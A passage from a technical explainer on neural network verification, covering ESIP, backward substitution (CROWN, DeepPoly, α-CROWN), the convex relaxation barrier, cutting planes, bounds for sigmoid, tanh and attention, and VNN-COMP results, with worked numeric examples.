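The rival output is always at least 1.5 lower, but from separate concrete bounds we can only conclude that it is at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 higher.

The difference between the two formulas is (x₂ − x₁)/2 − 1.5, which is at most −0.5. But if the program still adds the rival's positive error of 1 from h₁, the bound becomes 0.5, and the query remains undecided.

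The correct class has the same error from h₁, so the program can subtract the errors as well. Subtracting the correct class's errors, 1 and 1, from the rival's, 1 and 0, leaves 0 and −1. Neither is positive, so the program adds no error to the upper bound on the difference. That bound is −0.5, which proves that the rival cannot win.

In general, if c is the correct class, the network is safe when, for every rival class t and every x in the box,

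q_t(x) − q_c(x) + Σ max(0, E_t,h − E_c,h) < 0

where the sum runs over all hidden neurons h. Subtracting first can never give a looser test than adding up the errors of each class separately. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this refinement to Neurify's code.

Lemma 1 in their 2020 paper misstates the condition by summing over the negative differences instead of the positive ones. That sum gives a lower bound on the rival's lead, which cannot prove that the lead is always negative. For example, suppose the rival's score is ReLU(h₁) and the correct class's score is always 1.5. The printed condition gives at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which would imply that the network is safe, but at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the rival scores 2 and wins. The corrected condition gives 0.5, so the query remains undecided.

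This is probably a misprint, because the paper has the right signs in the looser test just before the lemma, and the *DEEPSPLIT* paper adds the positive errors when it computes an upper bound. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio treat each linear condition on the outputs as one more linear layer, so multiplying the error matrix by that layer's weights does the subtraction.

### What the error matrix records

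According to Henriksen's thesis, VeriNet and Neurify's code computed identical bounds before any splitting. VeriNet's contributions were to use the error matrix for more than computing bounds and to extend the method to sigmoid and tanh.

The width of a neuron's bounds is the width of its formula's range plus the sizes of all the errors in its row. In the three-neuron example, the output bounds are 7/6 wide. The formula x/6 contributes 1/3 of this width, the error from a contributes 1/6, and the errors from b and c contribute 1/3 each. The matrix shows how much each earlier neuron directly adds to the looseness of the bounds. If the verifier splits one of these neurons, that neuron's error disappears in both of the resulting cases.

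VeriNet uses the entries in the output rows of the error matrix to choose which neuron to split. This matrix is already available after the forward pass. Neurify instead estimated how strongly the output responds to each neuron, which takes a separate backward pass through the network.

The matrix's entries can understate a neuron's influence, though. In the same example, a has the smallest error at the output, but b and c are unstable only because the bounds on a are loose. The true range of b's input is [0, 1] and that of c's input is [−1, 0], so with exact bounds on a, both would be stable and have no error. The matrix lists these errors under b and c, although they originate in a. Henriksen and Lomuscio later called this the indirect effect of a split and designed DEEPSPLIT to estimate it as well.

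## Which other forms of symbolic propagation give tighter bounds?

ESIP must bound each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines so that it can carry a fixed error forward. Other forms of symbolic propagation allow the two lines to have different slopes. The best known is backward substitution, which works from a neuron back to the inputs. Its bounds are often tighter than ESIP's, but all methods that relax each ReLU separately share the same limit on how tight their bounds can be.

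### Working back from the output

Fast-Lin, an early form of backward substitution for ReLU networks, requires the two lines to be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues removed this restriction in CROWN, a more general method they introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Singh, Gehr and colleagues published a closely related method, DeepPoly, in 2019. Henriksen and Lomuscio call backward substitution reversed symbolic interval propagation (RSIP).

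To find an upper bound on an output, the program writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. It replaces each of these values with one of the two lines that bound its ReLU from above and below. If the value has a positive coefficient, raising it raises the output, so the program uses the upper line. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower line. For a lower bound, it makes the opposite choices. The result is a formula in the last hidden layer's inputs, which the program rewrites in terms of the previous layer's values, collecting matching terms. It repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain.

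The lines depend on each neuron's concrete bounds, so the program has to run the same procedure for every earlier layer first.

Henriksen's three-neuron network from the previous section shows the effect. Its input x lies in [−1, 1], its neurons compute a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(a) and c = ReLU(−a), and its output is y = b + c. The true range is [0, 1], and ESIP gives [−1/6, 1]. Suppose that every lower line has slope 1:

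1. The input of a ranges over [−1, 1], so a lies between x and (x + 1)/2.
2. The input of b is a, which these lines place in [−1, 1]. The input of c is −a. Here a has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound uses its lower line, and −a ≤ −x ≤ 1. The lower bound is −(x + 1)/2 ≥ −1.
3. The upper lines give b ≤ (a + 1)/2 and c ≤ (1 − a)/2. In the sum, a cancels, so y ≤ 1. The lower lines give b ≥ a and c ≥ −a, so y ≥ 0.

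The bounds are exact because a cancels before the program replaces it with a line. A forward pass with the same lines and two formulas per neuron would replace a immediately, using its upper line in b and its lower line in c, and would get the looser bounds [−1, 3/2].

Backward substitution can give tighter bounds than ESIP because it is free to choose the slopes of the lines, not because it works in the other direction. If the upper and lower lines are parallel, the slope is the same whichever line the program picks, and the upper line's constant enters the bound exactly where ESIP would add a positive error. The two methods therefore agree when they use the same concrete bounds on the hidden neurons. In the example, backward substitution with parallel lines also gives [−1/6, 1].

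### What the backward passes cost

Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running time as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers of n neurons each, because bounding each layer takes a separate chain of matrix multiplications back through all the layers before it. They report that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

Brix and Noll say that the running time of Neurify's forward pass grows linearly with the number of layers, while that of backward substitution grows quadratically. This comparison is fair when few neurons are unstable. But each unstable neuron adds a column to ESIP's error matrix, which every later layer has to multiply by its weights. If most neurons are unstable, the running time of the forward pass also grows quadratically with depth.

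Henriksen and Lomuscio found that RSIP often gives tighter bounds than ESIP, but that ESIP's intermediate results are better for choosing which neuron to split. DEEPSPLIT therefore runs both.

### Choosing the slope of the lower line

Any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, because az is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The upper line through the two ends of the graph is the best possible, so only the slope a is left to choose.

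CROWN and DeepPoly use the same rule as Debona, setting the lower line's slope a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower and upper lines, which is |l|(u − l)/2 for slope 1 and u(u − l)/2 for slope 0. For l = −3 and u = 1, these areas are 6 and 2, so the rule selects slope 0. Parallel lines would enclose an area of 3.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the slopes. For each method, they measured the largest distance from an image within which it could prove that the network would not choose a particular wrong class. For a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits, CROWN increased this distance by 19 to 21%, depending on how they measured distance. For a seven-layer classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the increase was 26%. CROWN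 took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

The smallest area at each neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound at the output. Take the earlier network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both lower lines have slope a, then

y ≥ a(x₁ + x₂) + a(x₁ − x₂) = 2ax₁ ≥ −2a.

The parallel lines have slope a = ½, which gives ESIP's lower bound of −1. Slope 0 gives the exact bound, 0, and slope 1 gives −2. Both neurons' inputs range over [−2, 2]. Every slope encloses the same area when the range is symmetric, so the rule defaults to slope 1, which is the worst choice here.

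Kern and colleagues point out the further drawback that bisecting the input box can loosen the bounds in later layers. This can happen when a neuron's new bounds switch its slope from 0 to 1 or back. Their program therefore keeps the bounds from the larger box wherever those are tighter.

### Debona drops the parallel lines

Debona brings this slope rule to the family of tools that includes Neurify and VeriNet. Brix and Noll present it in their paper as a partial re-implementation of Neurify, but in the notes with their public code they call it a fork, or modified copy, of VeriNet. In those notes, they also credit the DeepPoly paper with publishing the idea of independent bounds first. Because Debona doesn't use parallel lines, it can't carry fixed errors forward, so it traces each neuron's dependencies back to the inputs.

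Brix and Noll tested two versions of Debona, so their results separate the effect of faster code from that of tighter bounds. Debona 1.0 computes the same initial bounds as Neurify but runs faster, and Debona 1.1 adds the new lower lines. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, Neurify took 83.8 seconds per image on average, version 1.0 took 31.1, and version 1.1 took 13.1. The new lines also reduced the average number of cases from 2,728 to 1,198. These averages cover only the images that all three programs settled.

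The gain was clearest on a small convolutional network, where version 1.0 proved 674 of 1,000 images robust and version 1.1 proved 865.

Tighter bounds did not always help find counterexamples. On a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the number of images proved robust rose from 17 to 59, but the number with a counterexample fell from 252 to 224. Brix and Noll suggest that the new bounds changed the order of the search, so that the program did not reach some counterexamples within the one-hour limit.

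### Fresh variables in a forward pass

A forward pass can get part of the same benefit by giving some hidden neurons their own variables. NeuroDiff, a tool that checks whether two networks are equivalent, introduced this technique in 2020, and Kern and colleagues refined it in 2022 for ordinary verification queries.

When the pass reaches a selected unstable neuron, the program stores the neuron's lower and upper formulas and replaces its value with a fresh variable v. Later formulas contain v alongside the inputs, and terms in v can cancel. To obtain concrete bounds, the program replaces any remaining v with the lower or upper formula, depending on the sign of v's coefficient.

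In the three-neuron network, the program stores x and (x + 1)/2 as the bounds on a, then continues with v. The upper lines give b ≤ (v + 1)/2 and c ≤ (1 − v)/2, so y ≤ 1. The lower lines give y ≥ v − v = 0. This gives the exact range, [0, 1], as backward substitution does, but in a single forward pass.

Giving every neuron a fresh variable would be a mistake. Once a neuron gets a fresh variable v, its formula is just v, so its earlier variables, including the inputs, can no longer cancel against those in other neurons' formulas. If all the neurons in a layer get fresh variables, all earlier variables disappear from the formulas. The stored formulas refer only to the network's inputs, so they also lose some of the relations between fresh variables.

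Kern and colleagues therefore allow at most 20 fresh variables in total. Within each layer, the number of fresh variables can be at most half the number of neurons that are not always inactive. They prioritize unstable neurons with wide concrete bounds and skip the last hidden layer, because a fresh variable introduced there would have no later chance to cancel.

They tested their program on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It settled 178 of them in a total of 53 seconds. Without fresh variables but otherwise unchanged, it settled 169 in 1,391 seconds. With NeuroDiff's own rule, which gives fresh variables to the earliest unstable neurons, it also settled 178 but took 76 seconds. The program splits the input box, so these results apply to networks with few inputs.

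### Optimising the slopes

Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a program can also search for the slopes that give the tightest output bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which does this.

α-CROWN starts with slopes from a simple rule. It computes how the output bound would change if each slope changed slightly, then moves all the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the program moves it back to the nearest end. It can stop after any step, because the bounds are sound throughout. In the network with x₁ and x₂, the lower bound is −2a, so the search reduces a to 0 and finds the exact bound.

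(Xu and colleagues' printed formula minimises the lower bound over the slopes. This must be a misprint, because it would select the loosest bound, −2 in the example.)

Many earlier verifiers used a linear program (LP) for this step. The LP encloses each unstable ReLU in the triangle from the previous section and finds the largest or smallest output that the triangles allow. For fixed concrete bounds on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same output bound as the LP. But α-CROWN uses only computations that run well on graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues report that it can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the LP.

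α-CROWN can also beat such an LP, because changing the slopes tightens the bounds on hidden neurons as well. In the three-neuron network, c = ReLU(−a) is always 0. Parallel lines around the first ReLU put the input of c between −1 and 1/2, which gives the upper line c ≤ (1 − a)/3. An LP that keeps these bounds fixed allows a = 0 and c = 1/3. If α-CROWN changes the lower slope at a to 0, then a ≥ 0, so the input of c is never positive and c is exactly 0.

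Xu and colleagues show the same effect in an experiment. The LP with fixed hidden bounds was much tighter than unoptimised CROWN, but α-CROWN soon became tighter than the LP. A new LP that used α-CROWN's hidden bounds was slightly tighter still.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The upper bound in the network with x₁ and x₂ is harder to improve. The two upper lines give

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

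and the true maximum is 2. The lower slope a does not appear in this bound, so optimising it has no effect.

The LP also gives 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs have input 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. Tightening the hidden neurons' concrete bounds would not help either, because [−2, 2] is already exact for both.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies this limit for verifiers that relax each activation function separately, over given concrete bounds on its input. The tightest such relaxation is the smallest convex region containing the function's graph, which for an unstable ReLU is the triangle. The barrier is the best output bound these regions give. A verifier that uses larger regions, such as those between CROWN's pairs of lines, cannot get a better bound from the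 same concrete bounds.

Dual methods that start from the original network are limited by the same barrier. They attach a multiplier to each equation that defines the network, including the equations for the activation functions, and look for the multipliers that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues prove this limit for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, among other functions, and for max pooling over windows that don't overlap.

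The theorem assumes that the two approaches use the same concrete bounds on the hidden neurons, so α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than an LP with fixed hidden bounds without contradicting the theorem. For ReLU networks, the tightest version of the relaxation requires solving separate LPs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before solving the one for the output. α-CROWN cannot improve on this full sequence, because its bounds in each layer are at best as tight as those from the LPs, and looser bounds can only enlarge the triangles in later layers.

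Salman and colleagues measured how far the barrier lies from the truth, which the theorem does not determine. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One experiment concerned the robust error, the proportion of test images that the network can be made to misclassify by an allowed change. The table below gives the results for two digit classifiers with the same architecture, when each pixel can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

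| Training method | Robust error from exact search | Upper bound from the full LPs | Upper bound from fast propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make verification easier | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact search, a mixed-integer program with a one-hour limit, did not settle every image for the first network, but it shows that the LP bound was at least 27 percentage points too high. The second network was trained with the same kind of relaxation, and its LP bound was less than three points too high. The barrier is therefore a bigger problem for networks trained without regard to verification.

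The researchers also compared the distance within which the LPs could prove robustness with the distance at which an attack succeeded. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the proven distance. Part of this gap may exist because the attack does not always find the nearest adversarial example.

### Relaxing more than one ReLU at a time

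The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each activation function by itself. One way past it is to relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In the example, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, so

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂.

The right-hand side is at least 0 and at least x₁ + x₂, so the inequality holds throughout the box. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. The triangle doesn't include these inequalities because it uses only the range of x₁ + x₂, not the separate limits on x₁ and x₂.

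*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a stronger relaxation for single neurons. In its experiments, a fast propagation algorithm based on this relaxation outperformed the strongest possible method limited by the convex relaxation barrier.

Multi-neuron relaxations instead constrain several ReLUs together. In the example, the two ReLU inputs h₁ and h₂ can each reach 2, but not at the same point, because |h₁| + |h₂| is at most 2 everywhere in the box, so ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) ≤ 2. The verifier PRIMA (2021) uses such relaxations. Choosing which neurons to combine is difficult, since even 100 unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs.

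Semidefinite relaxations, which rewrite each ReLU as a quadratic constraint, can also capture interactions within a layer. Salman and colleagues note that these relaxations are sometimes tighter than the LP and sometimes looser, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

### Cutting planes in bound propagation

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any behaviour relevant to the query. Mixed-integer programming solvers have long used them. GCP-CROWN adds them to bound propagation by giving each one a multiplier, which it optimises much as α-CROWN optimises slopes.

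For example, let r₁ and r₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, and take the constraints r₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Both 1 + x₂ − r₁ and 1 − x₂ − r₂ are at least 0, so adding any non-negative multiple λ of them to y can only raise it:

y ≤ r₁ + r₂ + λ(1 + x₂ − r₁) + λ(1 − x₂ − r₂) = (1 − λ)(r₁ + r₂) + 2λ.

For λ between 0 and 1, replacing r₁ and r₂ with their usual upper lines gives y ≤ 3(1 − λ) + 2λ = 3 − λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the old bound of 3, and raising λ to 1 tightens it to 2 without an LP solver.

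BICCOS obtains its cutting planes from branch and bound. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists when neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy

s₁ + s₂ − s₃ ≤ 1,

and the verifier can use this constraint in all the other cases.

The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. According to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it jointly optimises the bounds on hidden neurons and outputs, tightens them with cutting planes from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and splits neurons where the bounds are still inconclusive.

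Splitting can also overcome the barrier, but it may take more cases. In the example, a verifier without cutting planes can prove y ≤ 2 by first splitting on the sign of h₁. If h₁ ≤ 0, the upper line of the other ReLU already gives y ≤ 2. If h₁ ≥ 0, the LP's upper bound on y is still 3, so the verifier has to split on h₂ as well. The proof then takes three final cases, whereas the two cutting planes prove the same bound without splitting.

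## Which activation functions and layers can these methods handle?

Symbolic interval propagation works for any operation that a program can bound between two linear functions. ReLU is the simplest case, and VeriNet also handles sigmoid, tanh and the usual layers of a convolutional image classifier. Other tools can also bound products, division and softmax, which makes it possible to verify small transformers.

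### The general rule

Linear operations add no looseness to the formulas passed through them. Any other operation needs a linear relaxation like the one for ReLU, with two linear functions that bound its output from below and above over the range of its inputs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to any network that is a graph of operations, including graphs where one result feeds several later operations.

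The operation doesn't have to be continuous. For example, rounding down to a whole number produces jumps, but the parallel lines z − 1 and z enclose it everywhere.

| Operation | Exact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer, convolution | Yes | Each output is a weighted sum with fixed weights |
| Average pooling | Yes | An average is a weighted sum with equal weights |
| Batch normalisation after training | Yes | It scales and shifts each value by fixed numbers |
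| Residual addition | Yes | It adds the values of two layers |
| Reshape, crop, transpose | Yes | They only move or drop values |
| ReLU | Only if stable | Its graph bends at zero |
| Sigmoid, tanh | No | Their graphs curve |
| Max pooling | Only if one value is always the largest | The largest value can change with the input |
| Product of two variables | No | Neither factor is a fixed weight |
| Softmax, layer normalisation | No | They divide by a quantity that depends on the input |

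Batch normalisation rescales values to a standard mean and spread. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. After training, it replaces these with stored constants μ and v and computes γ(x − μ)/√(v + δ) + β, where γ, β and δ are also constants. This is linear in x, so, as Henriksen and Lomuscio point out, VeriNet needs no relaxation for it. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes the mean and variance from the values it is currently processing, so its divisor changes with the input.

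A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. ESIP can add the two formulas and the two rows of errors, so errors from the same neuron can cancel. Suppose h = ReLU(z) with z in [−2, 2], and a later layer computes −h/2. ESIP represents h as z/2 with an error between 0 and 1, and −h/2 as −z/4 with an error between −½ and 0. Their sum is z/4 with an error between 0 and ½, so its range is [−½, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2], and the true range is [0, 1].

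Max pooling can reuse the ReLU lines, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Let a lie in [0, 4] and b in [1, 3]. Then a − b lies in [−3, 3], and the upper ReLU line gives

max(a, b) ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1.5.

The constant 4 is also a valid upper bound. The formula gives a tighter bound of 2 at a = 0 and b = 1, but a looser bound of 5 at a = 4 and b = 3. For a window of four values, a program can apply the same identity three times.

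### Three cases for an S-shaped function

The sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Henriksen and Lomuscio treat both as S-shaped functions. Such a function never decreases, curves upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, and has the same slope at z and −z.

Many lines lie above an S-shaped function on a given range [l, u]. VeriNet looks for the one that leaves the smallest area between itself and the function, which Henriksen and Lomuscio call the optimal upper line. The area under any line over [l, u] is the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint. The optimal line is therefore the valid line that is lowest at the midpoint. There are three cases:

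1. **The chord.** Any valid upper line must be at least as high as the function at both ends, so it cannot pass below the chord, the straight line joining those two points. If the chord is itself valid, it is optimal. This is the case when its slope is at most the function's slope at u.
2. **The tangent at the midpoint.** No valid line can pass below the function at (l + u)/2, and the tangent there touches it. If the chord is not valid but this tangent is, the tangent is optimal. To test it, the program only has to check that it is not below the function at l.
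3. **The tangent through the left end.** If neither line is valid, the optimal line passes through (l, s(l)) and touches the curve at some point z* to the right of zero.

In the paper, the second case comes from differentiating the area, which gives the tangent point (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)) = (l + u)/2. Lower lines follow from the same rules by symmetry.

For the sigmoid on [−1, 3], the chord has slope 0.171, but the sigmoid's slope at 3 is only 0.045, so the chord cuts through the curve and can't serve as an upper bound. At the midpoint, z = 1, the sigmoid is 0.731 and its slope is 0.197. The tangent there has height 0.338 at z = −1, above the sigmoid's value of 0.269, so it is a valid and optimal upper bound.

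On [−3, 1.5], the chord's slope is 0.171 and the sigmoid's slope at 1.5 is 0.149, so the chord again fails. The tangent at the midpoint, −0.75, also fails because the curve still bends upwards there. At z = −3, this tangent falls to −0.169, far below the sigmoid's value of 0.047. The program therefore has to find z*.

No simple formula gives z*, so VeriNet approximates it step by step, starting at z₀ = u. In each step, it computes the slope of the line from (l, s(l)) to the current point on the curve, then moves to the positive point where the sigmoid has that slope:

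s′(zᵢ) = (s(zᵢ₋₁) − s(l))/(zᵢ₋₁ − l).

Since s′ = s(1 − s), each step requires only a square root and a logarithm. In the example, two steps are enough:

| Step | Tangent point | Slope | Height above the sigmoid at z = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.500 | 0.149 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1.270 | 0.171 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 1.264 | 0.172 | less than 0.00001 |

Henriksen and Lomuscio show that every point in this sequence lies to the right of z*, so the tangent at each one is a valid upper line. The program can therefore stop after any number of steps and still be sound, apart from rounding errors.

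The optimal line depends on both ends of the range, l and u. With l = −3, it is the chord for u up to about 1.26, the tangent through the left end for u between about 1.26 and 5.53, and the tangent at the midpoint for larger u.

### Why the smallest area can give a looser bound

As with ReLU, the smallest area doesn't guarantee the tightest output bound, because some parts of the range may affect later layers more than others. On [−1, 3], the smallest-area upper line is about 0.197z + 0.534, which reaches 1.124 at z = 3, although a sigmoid can never exceed 1.

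Suppose a network takes input z and outputs s(z). The optimal line then gives an upper bound of 1.124. The tangent at z = 3 encloses more area but gives 0.953, the exact maximum. If the network outputs s(z) − 0.2z instead, the optimal line gives 0.538, close to the true maximum of 0.531, and the tangent gives 0.972.

ESIP makes this problem worse because it carries a single error per neuron. The two lines around an S-shaped function generally have different slopes, unlike the ReLU lines, and the VeriNet paper takes the largest distance between them as the error. On [−1, 3], the lower line is the chord, and the distance to the upper line grows from 0.069 at the left end to 0.172 at the right, so ESIP records an error of 0.172.

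An upper line parallel to the chord would touch the sigmoid near z = 1.27 and lie only 0.124 above the chord. It would enclose slightly more area, 0.495 instead of 0.481, but reduce ESIP's error by 28%. So the area-optimal line is not the best choice for ESIP, the propagation method in the same paper. Backward substitution can make better use of the area-optimal line because it can keep both slopes.

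### Early results on sigmoid and tanh networks

In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with DeepPoly on sigmoid and tanh classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 3,000 hidden neurons. The maximum change allowed to each pixel ranged from 0.005 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted only the queries that each tool proved safe, because DeepPoly does not search for counterexamples. VeriNet proved significantly more, and they considered the optimal lines the most likely reason. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the tools also used different propagation methods. They did plot separate results for VeriNet without splitting and with splitting under a one-hour limit.

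*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested a wider set of networks with a pixel change of 0.012. On handwritten digits, VeriNet settled 556 of 600 queries for tanh networks and 581 of 600 for sigmoid networks, but it settled none of the 1,200 corresponding queries on CIFAR-10.

Loose bounds may not explain that zero. König ran VeriNet through DNNV, a common interface for verifiers, and DNNV's version of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone program. Many tools in the study returned errors on networks they should have been able to read, even though all the networks were in the standard ONNX format. A tool may therefore fail to process a network even if it supports all of the network's operations.

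### What the tools declare

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reproduces the VeriNet developers' description of what the tool supported for the competition. They list three activation functions, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. They also list fully connected, convolutional, max pooling, average pooling and batch normalisation layers, along with reshape, crop and transpose operations and additive residual connections. All of these are linear except the activation functions and max pooling. The list does not include products of two variables, division or softmax, so it does not cover transformers.

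VeriNet supported a broad range of layers and activation functions for the time. In the same competition, the OVAL verifier supported fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, max pooling and average pooling. But α,β-CROWN already supported recurrent networks and transformers through its library auto_LiRPA.

auto_LiRPA applies backward substitution to a graph of operations instead of a fixed sequence of layers. Each type of operation needs its own rule for computing linear bounds. When a value feeds several later operations, the program can add up the coefficients that come back along each path. In the 2026 description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, its developers list convolution, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks, transformers and general computation graphs. The nonlinear functions include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions.

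PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, has similarly wide coverage but uses zonotopes. Its developers say it handles fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, with activation functions including ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and rounding down. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reproduces their statement that PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks.

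Not every current tool aims for this breadth. Bright, a new entrant in 2026, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

Tools that accept the same networks can get very different results, as two benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2026 show. One checks predictions for electrical power grids, using networks that combine ReLU with sigmoid, squares, sine and cosine. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of its 69 queries and PyRAT settled 40. The other consists of traffic-sign classifiers that use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of its 45 queries, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one, but no tool proved any of the queries safe.

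### Bounding attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its attention layers then mix information between patches. For each patch, linear layers compute a query q, a key k and a value v, which are themselves lists of numbers. The layer then computes:

1. a score for each pair of patches i and j, by multiplying the matching entries of qᵢ and kⱼ and adding the products;
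2. weights for each patch i, by applying softmax to its scores, which makes them positive and gives them a sum of 1;
3. a new list for patch i, by adding up the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight.

The queries, keys and values pass through exactly. The scores do not, because both factors depend on the input. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then (x − a)(y − c) and (b − x)(y − c) are never negative. Expanding these products gives

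cx + ay − ac ≤ xy ≤ cx + by − bc.

For x in [1, 2] and y in [−1, 1], the bounds on xy are −x + y + 1 and −x + 2y + 2. The largest distance between them is the product of the two widths, (b − a)(d − c), which is 2 here. Halving both widths reduces this distance to a quarter, while wide ranges make the bounds very loose. Other valid pairs of bounds exist, and which pair is tightest again depends on the rest of the network.

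Softmax turns scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The dependency problem appears here too, because each exponential is in both the numerator and the denominator. With two scores, each in [0, 1], the first exponential lies in [1, 2.72] and the sum in [2, 5.44]. Dividing these ranges gives [0.18, 1.36], although a weight can never exceed 1.

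Dividing both by the first exponential removes the repetition:

weight of a₁ = 1/(1 + e^(a₂ − a₁)).

This is the sigmoid of a₁ − a₂. The difference lies in [−1, 1], so the weight lies in [0.27, 0.73]. That range is exact, and a verifier could also keep a formula for the weight by using the linear bounds described earlier for S-shaped functions. With more scores, the denominator contains one exponential for each difference aⱼ − aᵢ. The differences and the sum are linear. The exponential and the reciprocal curve upwards on the ranges that occur here, so a chord bounds each of them from above and a tangent bounds it from below.

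The last step multiplies the attention weights by the values, so it needs the product bounds again. By then, both factors carry errors from earlier steps. Each attention layer contains several successive relaxations, compared with one in an ordinary ReLU layer.

### Splitting functions that never become linear

Splitting a ReLU at zero gives two linear parts. A sigmoid or a product is still curved after any number of splits, so the verifier has to choose where to split, and some error always remains. VeriNet is therefore complete only for ReLU networks.

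VeriNet splits the input interval of a neuron with an S-shaped activation function at the point p where the function is halfway between its values at the interval's endpoints. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3], p is about 0.45.

GenBaB, the splitting method that Shi and colleagues developed for α,β-CROWN, looks for the split point that minimizes the total area between the lower and upper lines in the two parts. With VeriNet's lines on [−1, 3], the area is 0.48 before splitting. VeriNet's split, which halves the output range, only reduces it to 0.18 because too much of the curve remains in the right-hand part. Splitting at the midpoint of the interval reduces it to 0.10, and the best split, near 1.3, reduces it to 0.08.

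To save time during verification, GenBaB searches for the best split points beforehand. For each nonlinear function in the network, it goes through a grid of possible ranges and stores the best split point for each range in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest range. The table depends on the network but not on the query, so GenBaB can reuse it for any number of inputs.

GenBaB also handles functions with several inputs and values that feed several functions. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the memory value goes into both a multiplication and a tanh. Splitting this value's range tightens the bounds on both functions, so GenBaB adds up the areas for the two when choosing where to split. To decide which neuron to split, it estimates how much each candidate would improve the output bound, reusing linear bounds it has already computed.

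Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and on LSTMs and vision transformers. Splitting helped most with strongly curved functions. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, it raised the share of queries proved safe from 4% to 60%.

### The transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team based VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark on this work and simplified the networks to make verification feasible. One network has two layers and splits each CIFAR-10 image into 4 patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, so each layer runs three attention computations in parallel. Both also use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which removes one source of division. They classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

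Each query allows every pixel to change by 1/255 of its range and has a time limit of 100 seconds. The team ran an attack with 1,000 restarts on each candidate image and removed the images for which the attack found a counterexample. The team also removed images that a basic CROWN-like method could easily prove robust, then randomly selected 100 of the remaining images for each network.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN reported 123 of the 200 queries safe, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 safe. The benchmark provides little evidence on whether ACT's additional answers are correct. The benchmark's developers warn that it may not expose a verifier that wrongly reports "safe", because they removed most queries with counterexamples.

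## How does VeriNet turn bounds into a verdict?

When the bounds alone don't settle a query, VeriNet searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the query into two cases and repeats the process on each. Henriksen and Lomuscio introduced this procedure in 2020. A year later they improved it in *DEEPSPLIT*, which VeriNet then incorporated.

### The 2020 procedure

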